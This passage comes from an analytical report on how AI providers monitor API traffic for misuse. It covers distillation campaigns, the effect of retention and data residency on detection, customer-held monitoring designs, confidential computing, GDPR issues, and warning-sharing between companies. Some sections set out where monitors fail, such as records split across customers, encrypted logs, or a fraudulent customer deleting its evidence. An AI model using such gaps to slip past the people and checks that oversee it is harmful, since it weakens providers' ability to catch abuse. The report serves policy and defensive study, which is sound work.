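That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also produce. The prompts could look ordinary too. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with complete reasoning, as many legitimate customers might. Monitoring each account separately would have given little reason for suspicion. The campaign became visible when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

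Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic could see this shift because it was already following the accounts as a group.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a similar operation, which aimed to extract the private reasoning its models produce before they answer. The earliest activity OpenAI observed dates from the first week of July. In November, OpenAI said it was banning thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and in some weeks tens of thousands, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). OpenAI removes whole networks of linked accounts at once.

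These figures show that the companies link accounts on a large scale, but not how accurately. Neither company has said how many accounts it banned by mistake, and neither can know how many campaigns it missed. Both have a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying their models, as well as a safety concern, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards. Distillation may be unusually easy to detect by pooling records, because training a model takes a huge number of similar requests, whereas someone planning a single poisoning would make far fewer.

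### When pooling the prompts adds little

One argument against central logging is that much dangerous misuse is visible in a single conversation. Brown and colleagues' standard monitor caught essentially all attacks within a single agent's conversation, at a false-positive rate of 5% per session. An immediate check is also more useful than a log when someone asks about a nerve agent, because a reviewer who reads the log a week later can no longer withhold the answer. Anthropic also runs immediate checks under zero data retention (ZDR).

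Metadata is also often stored centrally even when the text is not. Anthropic traced the three distillation campaigns largely through internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. OpenAI's residency commitments don't cover account details, so the company could notice that 300 accounts shared a credit card even if it stored their prompts in different countries. The worked example, with its four isolated stores, therefore overstates what a provider usually loses through data residency.

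Metadata is better at showing that accounts are connected than at showing what their users are doing. For example, three hundred accounts on one credit card might belong to a university department. Anthropic also relied on the structure and subject of prompts to distinguish distillation from normal use, and a provider that keeps no text cannot review past prompts.

A campaign's records may also be stored in one region even when its victims are spread across several. The Russian group attacked organisations in Europe, the Middle East, Asia and North Africa, but regional storage depends on the settings of the account that sends the requests. If the group had used one account with a regional log, that log would have contained as much evidence as a global one. A stolen API key likewise belongs to one customer, whose records a provider will often keep in one place. In the worked example, the chance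 of detection in such a case is 73%, or 84% if the provider leaves each regional alarm at 3 and accepts more false alarms.

Deletion therefore threatens detection more than regional storage does. Storing European logs separately hides a pattern only if the campaign also has accounts elsewhere, and metadata may still connect those accounts. If a provider keeps no log for an account, it loses the history of every campaign that uses that account, wherever the campaign operates.

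There is a stronger case that detection suffers when records are split between companies. The networks behind the distillation campaigns used both Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, and Moonshot's mix of account types made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. In some cases, other companies that had seen the same activity helped Anthropic confirm who was responsible (see "Sharing warnings between companies and with authorities").

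### What nobody has measured

No provider appears to have published how much misuse it detects in real traffic with and without retention. Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that monitoring has to look across interactions, but neither supports this with a detection rate. The nearest substitutes are the simulations by Isak and Dressman and by Brown and colleagues, which showed gains of about 30 and 11 percentage points, respectively.

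The gap is part of a wider problem, which is that evidence on how well AI safeguards work in practice is limited. Bengio and colleagues attribute this partly to companies releasing new models too quickly for anyone to test the safeguards under realistic conditions.

A provider could answer part of the question with records it already has. It could take the logs of confirmed misuse campaigns, hide the history or separate the records by region, rerun its monitors and count how many campaigns they still find. This test would not cover campaigns the provider never noticed. To estimate those, its staff could run harmless imitations of attacks amid real traffic and count how many the monitors catch under each arrangement. Anthropic's temporary return to zero data retention for some customers can't answer the question, because nobody can search deleted prompts for missed attacks.

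Until a provider runs such tests, its argument under the GDPR's necessity requirement relies on sound statistical reasoning, a few striking cases and two simulations. There is even less evidence for any particular retention period. Neither simulation compared 30 days of history with 10 or 90, so the common choice of 30 days is based on providers' judgement rather than a published measurement.

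## Running the monitor where the customer keeps the data

OpenAI and Anthropic now each offer some business customers a system that keeps their prompt history in cloud storage the customer controls, or under encryption, and uses the provider's software to search it for misuse. Customers had objected to leaving 30 days of prompts with a provider, but under zero data retention (ZDR) the provider had nothing to search.

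### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing to catch misuse that looks harmless when each request is viewed alone. In OpenAI's example, quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect.

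The rollout to API customers began on 22 September 2026. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's account based on OpenAI's implementation guide, explains what happens to an interaction:

1. If a safety classifier refers the interaction for further review, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and the response.
2. The system writes the encrypted record to the customer's own storage on Amazon S3 or Microsoft Azure, with a 30-day expiry. The customer may not set its storage to delete the record sooner.
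3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy of the text.
4. If the software finds a likely violation, OpenAI sees only the category and severity of the alert.

OpenAI says the customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own systems. If the customer turns on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't open a record. But OpenAI's software still has to read the text to analyse it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that a promise about what employees can see doesn't cover what the company's systems can see.

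Storing only selected interactions protects privacy but can weaken detection. In the worked example in "What detection loses when records are split", a monitor that had the scores of all 64 requests in a campaign caught it 84% of the time. Suppose instead that the classifier refers only requests that score above 2 and the monitor counts each user's referrals. The log would then hold about 2% of ordinary requests and 7% of the campaign's. An alarm at seven referrals would catch the campaign only 13% of the time and would falsely flag 0.06% of innocent users.

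If the classifier referred every request that scored above 1, the chance of detection would rise to 41% at the same false-alarm rate, but the log would hold 16% of ordinary requests. OpenAI could avoid much of this loss by also adding up the scores of requests it doesn't store, since a score contains no text.

According to OpenAI's developer documentation, Private Retention, the version that OpenAI runs on its own servers, may keep flagged content and a sample of requests, but it does not cover live voice or image generation. In August, OpenAI had described an option in which the customer would control the encryption keys to records on OpenAI's servers. But Private Retention has an exception that lets staff read logs when the law requires it, which suggests that OpenAI can decrypt at least some of them. Without the keys, it could give a court only encrypted text.

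### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system analyses a rolling window of a customer's traffic, in which new records replace the oldest ones. According to Anthropic, the system looks for attempts to develop cyberattack or biological weapons capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. The DeepLearning.AI article gives the retention period as 30 days, the same as for the log Anthropic keeps itself.

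The window appears to include ordinary traffic as well as flagged requests. If so, Anthropic's system should be better than OpenAI's at catching campaigns that leave faint clues, but the customer must also protect much more sensitive text.

Customers can choose each of three options separately: storage in their own cloud account, their own encryption keys, and fully automated review. A bank that moves the log to its own account but does not choose fully automated review could therefore still have Anthropic's staff reading flagged conversations.

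Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer's cloud company bills for storage, reads, writes and "egress" (moving data out of its storage). The egress fee suggests that the monitoring software may copy records out of the customer's account to analyse them, so a log stored in Frankfurt could be analysed elsewhere.

Anthropic aimed to make the system broadly available in autumn 2026, and it has been in public beta since November. Companies can request access, but applying does not guarantee it, according to Anthropic's request page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. In the meantime, Anthropic has extended its temporary ZDR exception to Fable 5.2, which it added to its list of covered models in November.

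### Who learns of a flag and who can act on it

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert (CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). Anthropic's new system goes further in one respect by sending the alert to the customer too.

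| | Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What the log holds | Interactions that a classifier refers, plus a sample | A rolling window of traffic |
| Who stores it | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this option |
| Who learns of a flag | The customer, in full; OpenAI, by category and severity | The customer |
| Who reviews the text | The customer's staff; OpenAI's only if the customer shares it | The customer's staff, under fully automated review |
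| Who can cut off access | OpenAI for the whole customer; the customer for its own users | Anthropic for the whole customer; the customer for its own users |

If a customer ignores a serious warning, OpenAI still knows its category and severity and can use them to decide whether to act. Anthropic says in its announcement that flags go directly to the customer, whose own people "take it from there", but doesn't say whether it also receives a copy. Anthropic can still block requests with its real-time classifiers and close accounts that break its rules, but it may have less reason to look at an account if it doesn't know about the flag.

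OpenAI may have to judge a customer without seeing what the customer did. A firm that tests security by attacking its clients' systems, with their permission, could trigger the same alert as a criminal. To clear itself, the firm may have to share the conversations it wanted to keep private.

Both systems also shift work from providers to customers. At the 1.47% false-positive rate in Brown and colleagues' simulation, a bank whose staff held 100,000 conversations a month would have 1,470 false alarms to review. A large bank already employs people who could do this work.

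### Sealing data while a computer uses it

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing also protects the data while the computer is working on it. The processor encrypts a section of memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the machine's administrators see only scrambled data.

The customer also needs to know what program is running inside, and can check this through remote attestation. When the program starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the program's code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects. It releases the prompt, or the key to a stored log, only if they match.

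OpenAI is testing the technique for the model itself. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a small group of business customers began a pilot in November and that OpenAI has given no date for general release. Private Inference protects a prompt while the model answers it, and Private Safety Processing handles the history afterwards.

With attestation, a customer could check what a misuse monitor sends out instead of relying on the provider's promise. If the monitor ran in sealed hardware, and someone the customer trusted had read its code, the fingerprint would show that it could send out only a category and a severity. Providers have good reason to keep their detection methods secret, since attackers would study them, but an independent auditor could inspect the code under a confidentiality agreement and publish the fingerprint of the version it had approved.

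The auditor would then have to approve every update, but a provider may need to change its classifiers within hours when a new jailbreak spreads. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure, lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the challenges of these designs in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Incidents are hard to investigate because engineers can't look inside the sealed memory, and appeals are hard to resolve because the provider's staff can't read the disputed text.

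The hardware has weaknesses too. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors with this protection. An attacker with these keys can forge an attestation. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which most criminals lack but the company that owns the data centre has.

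*private ai clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that Apple, Google and Meta already run AI services on confidential hardware. It argues that such services benefit privacy but lack the guarantees of end-to-end encryption, because users must still trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse-monitoring systems. The monitoring systems are especially relevant here because confidential hardware protects a prompt from the company's engineers but does not stop a monitor running inside it from sending out the full text of every suspicious request, if it is configured to do so.

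### Group summaries and regional monitors

Anthropic also built Clio, a tool for studying conversations in bulk without having people read them, and described it in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts, so an analyst might see that many people are asking for help with tax returns but not what any one of them wrote. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics Anthropic knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

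Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. To ban such accounts, someone has to trace the group of conversations back to them, which Anthropic allows for safety work under strict access controls.

The rule that discards small groups also hides someone who is planning a poisoning alone, so Clio is better suited to finding large campaigns than to replacing review of individual users. It also needs conversations to summarise, so a log is still needed. A provider could run a similar tool inside each customer's storage and collect only the group descriptions. But if forty employees of an investment bank were working on the same unannounced merger, the description of their group could reveal the merger.

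Another design keeps a complete monitor in each region, with its own log, software and reviewers. Microsoft's Azure service comes close to this in Europe. To find campaigns that span regions, a provider could have its regional teams exchange scores without moving the text, provided the teams could tell which scores belonged to the same campaign.

Unlike customer-held records, regional monitoring does not require small customers to have their own storage or security staff, and it does not give a customer who is an attacker control of the evidence. It also suits countries that ban data exports but let foreign providers operate there. But the provider's employees still read customers' text, which many banks and law firms object to, and the provider has to hire a review team in every region.

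### How the law treats these designs

The GDPR still applies when a provider moves its log to the customer's storage, because decrypting a prompt and comparing it with others is still processing personal data. The provider can also be a controller even if its staff see none of the text. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice held that the administrator of a Facebook fan page shared responsibility with Facebook for processing visitors' data, although the administrator received only anonymous statistics. An AI provider that decides what counts as misuse and receives a severity score has at least as much influence over the processing.

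The provider still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and, for sensitive data, an exception under Article 9. Customer-held storage makes the Article 6 basis easier to defend, because fewer people can reach the text and the provider keeps no copy. It helps less with Article 9, because protecting the data well doesn't by itself qualify a company for an exception. A provider could rely on a hospital's exception only while acting as the hospital's processor, and that role is hard to argue when the provider requires the monitoring and uses the signals to enforce its own rules.

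Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions, which is a problem for bans. A reviewer who sees only "cyber, high severity" can hardly correct a classifier's mistake, so a ban may still count as fully automated even if the reviewer approves it. The problem disappears if the customer's staff read the conversation and decide what to do about the employee who wrote it. Article 22 usually doesn't cover suspending a company's whole account, because it protects individuals.

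But when flags go to the customer, safety monitoring can become surveillance of employees. An employee who asked a chatbot about depression may have accepted that the provider's software would check the question, but not that a colleague in the security department would read it. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, has a say over introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. A German company may therefore need its works council's agreement before it switches on the monitor.

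Whether European data crosses a border depends on where the monitoring software runs and who operates it. If a provider's American company fetches records from a Frankfurt store and decrypts them in Virginia, the GDPR's transfer rules apply even if nobody reads the text. The text stays in Europe if the provider's Irish subsidiary runs the analysis in Frankfurt and nobody outside Europe can access the records.

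A decryption key held abroad is harder to classify. The EDPB's test is whether the sender makes data available to the recipient. A key is useless without access to the encrypted record, but a provider in Virginia with both a key and standing permission to fetch records can read them at any time. A regulator could reasonably treat that as making them available. If decryption also requires a key that the customer holds in Europe, the customer can end the provider's access by withdrawing that key, which would help in a transfer assessment. In 2021, the EDPB could not think of a technical measure that would protect readable data. A provider could argue that confidential computing is such a measure, though TEE.fail would weaken that argument.

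The signal may be personal data too. A severity score for a whole company usually isn't, but a score attached to an employee's hashed identifier can be, at least for the customer who can match the identifier to the employee. Sending it to the United States would then need a transfer ground, but such a short message is much easier to justify than a month of prompts. "Sharing warnings between companies and with authorities" covers what happens once the signal is passed on.

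Courts may still be able to obtain the log. A provider whose software can fetch and decrypt a customer's records might have "control" of them under the CLOUD Act. The DeepLearning.AI article noted in September that neither company had said whether a party suing the AI provider could obtain logs from a customer's servers. A litigant could also demand the log directly from the customer. The 2025 order to preserve OpenAI's logs did not affect ZDR customers because OpenAI had no logs of theirs. A customer that must now keep encrypted records for 30 days loses part of that protection.

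The designs help most with rules about who may read confidential material, such as section 203 of the German Criminal Code, if they stop the provider's staff from opening prompts. In Texas, a hospital's own security team can argue more convincingly than an AI company's analysts that it needs patient records for health care operations. OpenAI accepts patient data under Private Retention from customers that have signed its health care agreement.

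Storage rules also become easier to meet. An Indian payment company could keep the 30-day log in Mumbai, and software in Singapore could check the records as long as it deleted its copies within the central bank's time limit. A defence contractor gains less, because it still has to keep the records on American servers if the provider's software can decrypt them, but it avoids the risk that a foreign engineer at the provider will open a flagged missile design.

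### Attacks that involve several customers

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's explains how the software would compare text from different customers when it is protected by different encryption keys. If a fraud ring used stolen API keys from ten companies, OpenAI might receive ten moderate-severity alerts. Without account data or another clue linking them, they would look much like any other ten alerts in the same category.

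The monitor could send the provider a richer signal by turning each suspicious prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The provider could then look for matches between customers. But researchers at Cornell showed in 2023 that they could often reconstruct a short passage word for word from its embedding, so a bank might object to sending embeddings almost as much as to sending the prompts.

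The provider could also search the records where they are stored. If one customer discovers an attack and shares the prompts, the provider's analysts can write a detector for that method, run it on every other customer's log and collect only the number of matches. This would let the provider look for a known attack across customers without pooling their text. It would not find a campaign that no customer had noticed, and under OpenAI's design it could search only the interactions the system had selected for storage.

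These gaps affect only part of the traffic. OpenAI's system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, and Anthropic still keeps 30-day logs for most users of its covered models. The thousands of fraudulent accounts in the distillation campaigns would probably not qualify for customer-held storage, so the provider could still compare their records centrally. Cross-customer detection is weaker mainly when attackers work through approved companies, for example with stolen keys.

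### When the customer is the attacker

Sending a flag to the customer also helps most when the customer's API key has been stolen. In one case, criminals used a company's key for about three weeks. The company's log would have recorded their activity, and the company would have wanted to know about it. But if a fraudulent company had obtained the same storage option, the flag would warn it that its fraud had been noticed.

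Such a company could delete its log or withdraw its key. OpenAI's index might show that a record was missing, but it could not restore the text. OpenAI could suspend the account based on earlier signals, or move the customer to Safety Retention, which lets its staff read flagged requests from then on. Under Anthropic's system, the provider's response would depend on whether it had received any signal. Checking companies before giving them these options reduces the risk, but it doesn't help if a dishonest manager at a respectable company controls the people who review the flags.

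Eligibility checks also limit who gets the privacy benefits. A two-lawyer practice probably has no cloud storage team to manage the keys and nobody to review an alert at night. Anthropic says it is working to support outside products whose customers are eligible for its safeguards, which may help some small firms. Others will have to choose between letting a provider keep a log and using a less capable model.

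### Checking whether the systems work

Gogia told CBINEWS that the architecture was feasible and that verification was the hard part. A customer can check its own storage account to see which records exist and who has opened them, but it can't tell from this whether the monitor catches attacks. Neither can a regulator deciding whether a central log is still necessary. As of early September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper.

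OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would begin evaluating its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. These groups could test Private Safety Processing by running the same staged attacks through an ordinary 30-day log and through customer-held storage. Some attacks would have to use several customers' accounts, because a test confined to one customer would miss the weakness that matters most to fraud and espionage investigators.

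## Sharing warnings between companies and with authorities

If Anthropic bans a group of accounts for running a romance scam, the people behind them may move to ChatGPT or Gemini, and OpenAI and Google won't have the records Anthropic used to identify them. Anthropic would find it hard to justify sharing the conversations, which contain victims' names and details of their private lives, but it could send a shorter warning.

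### What a warning can contain

| What the sender shares | Example | Use to the recipient | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate trends | Romance-scam prompts in Portuguese doubled in October | Shows what to look for, but not who is doing it | Low |
| Technical indicators | A jailbreak text, or the address of a server used in an attack | High for jailbreaks and cyberattacks, low for scams | Low to moderate |
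| Hashed identifiers | A scrambled email address or card number | High if the same person has accounts at both companies | Moderate |
| Account names | The email address itself | Slightly higher, because the recipient can also spot near-matches | High |
| Excerpts | Messages written for a victim | Highest for judging intent and building a detector | Highest |

Sharing technical indicators offers the best balance of usefulness and privacy. Every provider can test a new jailbreak against its own models, and the jailbreak's text seldom identifies anyone once the sender has separated it from the account. Server addresses need more care because an IP address can be personal data. Even a trend can reveal information about someone if it is based on too few people. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) warn that analysts can sometimes extract facts about individuals from figures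 about groups.

Excerpts from real conversations can raise problems of sensitive data, professional secrecy and export control together. A provider can avoid most of these problems by having an analyst write an invented conversation that follows the scammers' script. The recipient could use it to build a detector, but not as evidence against a particular customer.

### Hashed identifiers after *EDPS v SRB*

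Whether hashing offers the benefit of an account name without the legal risk depends largely on a September 2025 judgment about a failed Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments. It passed 1,104 of these to the consultancy Deloitte, each labelled with a random code instead of a name. Only the SRB could match the codes to people. Some respondents complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

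In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the supervisor's argument that pseudonymised data is personal for everyone who holds it. The comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB) sent to Deloitte were personal data for the SRB, which had the key to the coding. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the writers by other means, such as cross-checking with other data. If the recipient can reasonably identify the people, the data is personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the sender. The court also held that the SRB's duty to tell people that Deloitte was a recipient did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify them, because the duty arises when the sender collects the data. The case concerned the EU institutions' own data protection law,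 which the court interprets in the same way as the GDPR.

Suppose Anthropic hashes the address anna@example.com and sends the hash to OpenAI with the label "romance scam". OpenAI can hash its own customers' addresses in the same way and look for a match. If it finds one, it knows the hash belongs to Anna, and it may also have her name and card details. The court described this kind of cross-checking, so the hash is personal data for OpenAI, and Anthropic must treat sending it as a disclosure of personal data.

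If Anna has no ChatGPT account, OpenAI can't immediately link her code to anyone. But it could hash lists of known email addresses until one matches, and it would recognise Anna if she signed up the next day. Anthropic can't know in advance which codes will match, so it would be wise to treat the whole list as personal data.

The SRB's codes could protect people because they were random. A random code would match nothing in OpenAI's records. To match records, both companies must be able to derive the same code for the same person, which also makes that person identifiable.

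The EDPB gives a similar example from advertising. Several websites send an advertising company a code derived from each visitor's device. The company never learns a name, but it uses the codes to follow people between sites and choose their adverts. The EDPB considers those people identified because the company can distinguish them and treat them differently. A provider that bans someone also treats them differently. A contractual promise by OpenAI not to look anyone up would not help much, because the EDPB does not treat a contractual prohibition as equivalent to a legal one. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the wording may still change.

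Anthropic could still share the code lawfully by relying on OpenAI's legitimate interest in preventing fraud, if the sharing passed the legitimate-interests test. Anthropic's privacy notice would have to mention other AI providers as possible recipients, and sending the code from Europe to the United States would need a transfer ground. Sharing the label "romance scam" is riskier than sharing the code, because the label may count as data about a criminal offence under Article 10.

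If OpenAI automatically closed any account that matched one labeled by Anthropic, the label itself could be an automated decision under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*. A user whom Anthropic had banned by mistake would then lose access to both services. It would be safer for OpenAI to use a match only as a reason to examine the account's activity on OpenAI's own service.

### How private set intersection works

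Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets two parties find out which entries their lists share without revealing the others. Suppose Anthropic has banned Anna and Boris, and OpenAI has banned Boris and Dmitri. Both companies convert email addresses to numbers with the same public rule, which gives 9 for Anna, 4 for Boris and 6 for Dmitri. Anthropic chooses 3 as its secret number and OpenAI chooses 5. After each calculation, they divide the result by 23 and keep only the remainder.

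1. Anthropic raises its numbers to the power of 3 and sends OpenAI the results, 16 for Anna and 18 for Boris.
2. OpenAI raises these to the power of 5 and returns them in the same order, as 6 and 3.
3. OpenAI raises its own numbers to the power of 5 and sends Anthropic the results, 12 for Boris and 2 for Dmitri, without saying which is which.
4. Anthropic raises these to the power of 3 and gets 3 and 8.

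The number 3 appears in both sets of results, so Anthropic learns that Boris is on both lists. The method works because raising a number to the power of 3 and then 5 gives the same result as raising it to the power of 5 and then 3. Anthropic can't connect the 8 to Dmitri without OpenAI's secret number. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can find the secret by trying every possibility.

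This protects Anna better than an ordinary hash, which would let OpenAI test guesses until it found her address. Here OpenAI receives only the number 16, which it can't test guesses against without Anthropic's secret. Under *EDPS v SRB*, Anthropic therefore has a good argument that the number is not personal data in OpenAI's hands. Boris's entry is still personal data for any company that learns of the match.

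Companies have used related methods on a large scale. Google's Password Checkup, released in 2019, told people whether their password had leaked without showing Google the password. In 2021, Apple planned to use private set intersection to find known child abuse images among photos people uploaded to its cloud. It dropped the plan in 2022 after critics warned that governments could demand searches for other material.

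Anthropic and OpenAI would still have to decide which lists to compare. Comparing two lists of banned users only finds people whom both companies have already banned. Comparing Anthropic's banned users with all of OpenAI's customers could produce new leads, but whoever receives the result learns something about people it had no reason to suspect. A dishonest participant could also add millions of guessed addresses to its list to discover whom the other company had banned, so the companies would need to limit the size of the lists or have them audited.

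Private set intersection also can't match a fraudster who uses a new email address at each provider. Card numbers are harder to replace, and shared payment methods helped Anthropic identify the DeepSeek accounts in its distillation investigation.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The main channel between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists:

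- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks;
- threats, which the Forum defines as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons.

Recipients may use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes, which include improving misuse monitoring and profiling attackers. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members exchanged collections of jailbreaks in the first year, and that the Forum used the agreement to develop test data on prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses. The Forum says this sharing led to concrete safety improvements but gives no figures.

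The agreement is better suited to attacks on models than to crimes that people commit with them. A jailbreak clearly qualifies, and the accounts of someone trying to manipulate a model may qualify too. A romance scammer who asks Claude for ordinary love letters is neither breaking into the model nor revealing a dangerous capability, so Anthropic's twelve accounts would probably fall outside the agreement. The members chose these limits themselves, and the Frontier Model Forum argues that a narrow scope keeps the information useful and the companies willing to take part.

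According to the Forum, companies are also discouraged from sharing by legal uncertainty and by fears of lawsuits, regulatory penalties and helping competitors. Part of the uncertainty comes from competition law rather than privacy law. If several of the largest AI companies share information about a customer and then all refuse to serve it, the customer could accuse them of a boycott. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law.

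Amazon and Microsoft both belong to the Forum, so it connects some of the companies that hold different parts of one attacker's record. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers are not members. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

### Cyber threats and child abuse images

Security companies have long exchanged technical indicators. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or with the federal government. They must first remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. An AI provider could use the act to share the address of a server that controls malware, but would have difficulty applying it to a romance scam or a request for help making a nerve agent.

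The act's protections expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed them only for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to bar the government from pressuring social media companies over speech. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections extended through 2035.

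Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the act first expired. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. That would affect AI companies more than established security firms, because many AI companies are only beginning to share. Daniel also said the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add terms for things like distillation attacks.

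A renewed act would protect companies only from liability under American law. If OpenAI's Irish subsidiary sent a German user's IP address to an American competitor, the subsidiary would still need a legal basis under the GDPR for sharing the address and a ground for transferring it to the United States.

The most developed system for sharing warnings between companies matches known images of child sexual abuse. Software such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA gives each image a fingerprint that stays similar when someone resizes or recolours the picture. NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse, distributes fingerprints of known images, and companies compare uploads with them. The method suits images because offenders share the same files repeatedly, and a match is strong evidence that a file is illegal. It suits AI prompts less well because two fraudsters rarely write identical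 prompts, and a novelist may write the same prompt as a criminal.

The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, goes further with its Lantern programme. Participating companies share email addresses, usernames and other clues from accounts that broke their child safety rules, and each recipient investigates on its own service. In the pilot, the file-hosting company Mega shared links that led Meta to remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts, pages and profiles. Competitors can therefore exchange identifiers, but such sharing is easier to justify for one serious and well-defined crime than for everything that an AI provider's usage policy prohibits.

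### When a provider may or must tell the authorities

US law requires a provider that learns of an apparent offence involving child abuse material to report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible and preserve the reported material for a year. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 for its first knowing failure to report. The law does not require providers to search for the material, and it lets them decide how much information about the user to include in a report. NCMEC passes reports to police in the United States and abroad.

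Other threats usually involve more judgment. The US Stored Communications Act restricts what communications providers may disclose. It allows but does not require them to give the contents of messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The act's definition of a governmental entity covers only American authorities, so a cautious provider might alert foreign police through the FBI. How far the act covers conversations with a chatbot is also unsettled, because the provider is itself the intended recipient of the user's messages.

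In Europe, the GDPR's provisions for protecting someone's life can cover a warning to the police. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is a hosting service. When a foreign authority demands data, Article 48 of the GDPR also applies.

### Tumbler Ridge

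On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence and its staff reviewed them. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed whether to contact the police and some had wanted to. OpenAI decided not to because it saw no credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone, but it contacted the police after the shooting.

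Data residency and retention limits did not cause this gap. The attacker used a consumer account, OpenAI had the text, and people had read it. Canada's federal privacy law lets a company disclose information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, or on its own initiative when it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime someone is about to commit. A lawyer could have doubted whether descriptions of violence without a stated plan met either condition. But OpenAI attributed its decision to its own threshold for referring users to the police, not to a legal prohibition.

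OpenAI also defended a high threshold by arguing that reporting too readily can invade people's privacy and cause distress, especially when police arrive unannounced at a young person's home. The concern is reasonable because many people write about violence in fiction or in anger and never act on it. A lower threshold would catch more future attackers but also send the police to more harmless users.

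Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. In a letter to Solomon later that month, the company said it had loosened its criteria, so that a user no longer had to reveal a target, a method and a time before OpenAI would consider a referral. The company said it would report the same account if it discovered it under the new rules. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police.

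OpenAI disclosed in the same letter that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. Its systems for catching returning users missed the account, and the company found it only after the police named the attacker. Both accounts were with OpenAI, so rules on sharing with competitors did not apply, and nothing suggests that privacy law prevented the company from linking them.

With customer-held monitoring, the customer could have to decide whether to call the police. If a school's AI service sent OpenAI only a category and a severity, the school would have to read the conversation and judge whether it was a threat or a short story.

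### The Medicare portal

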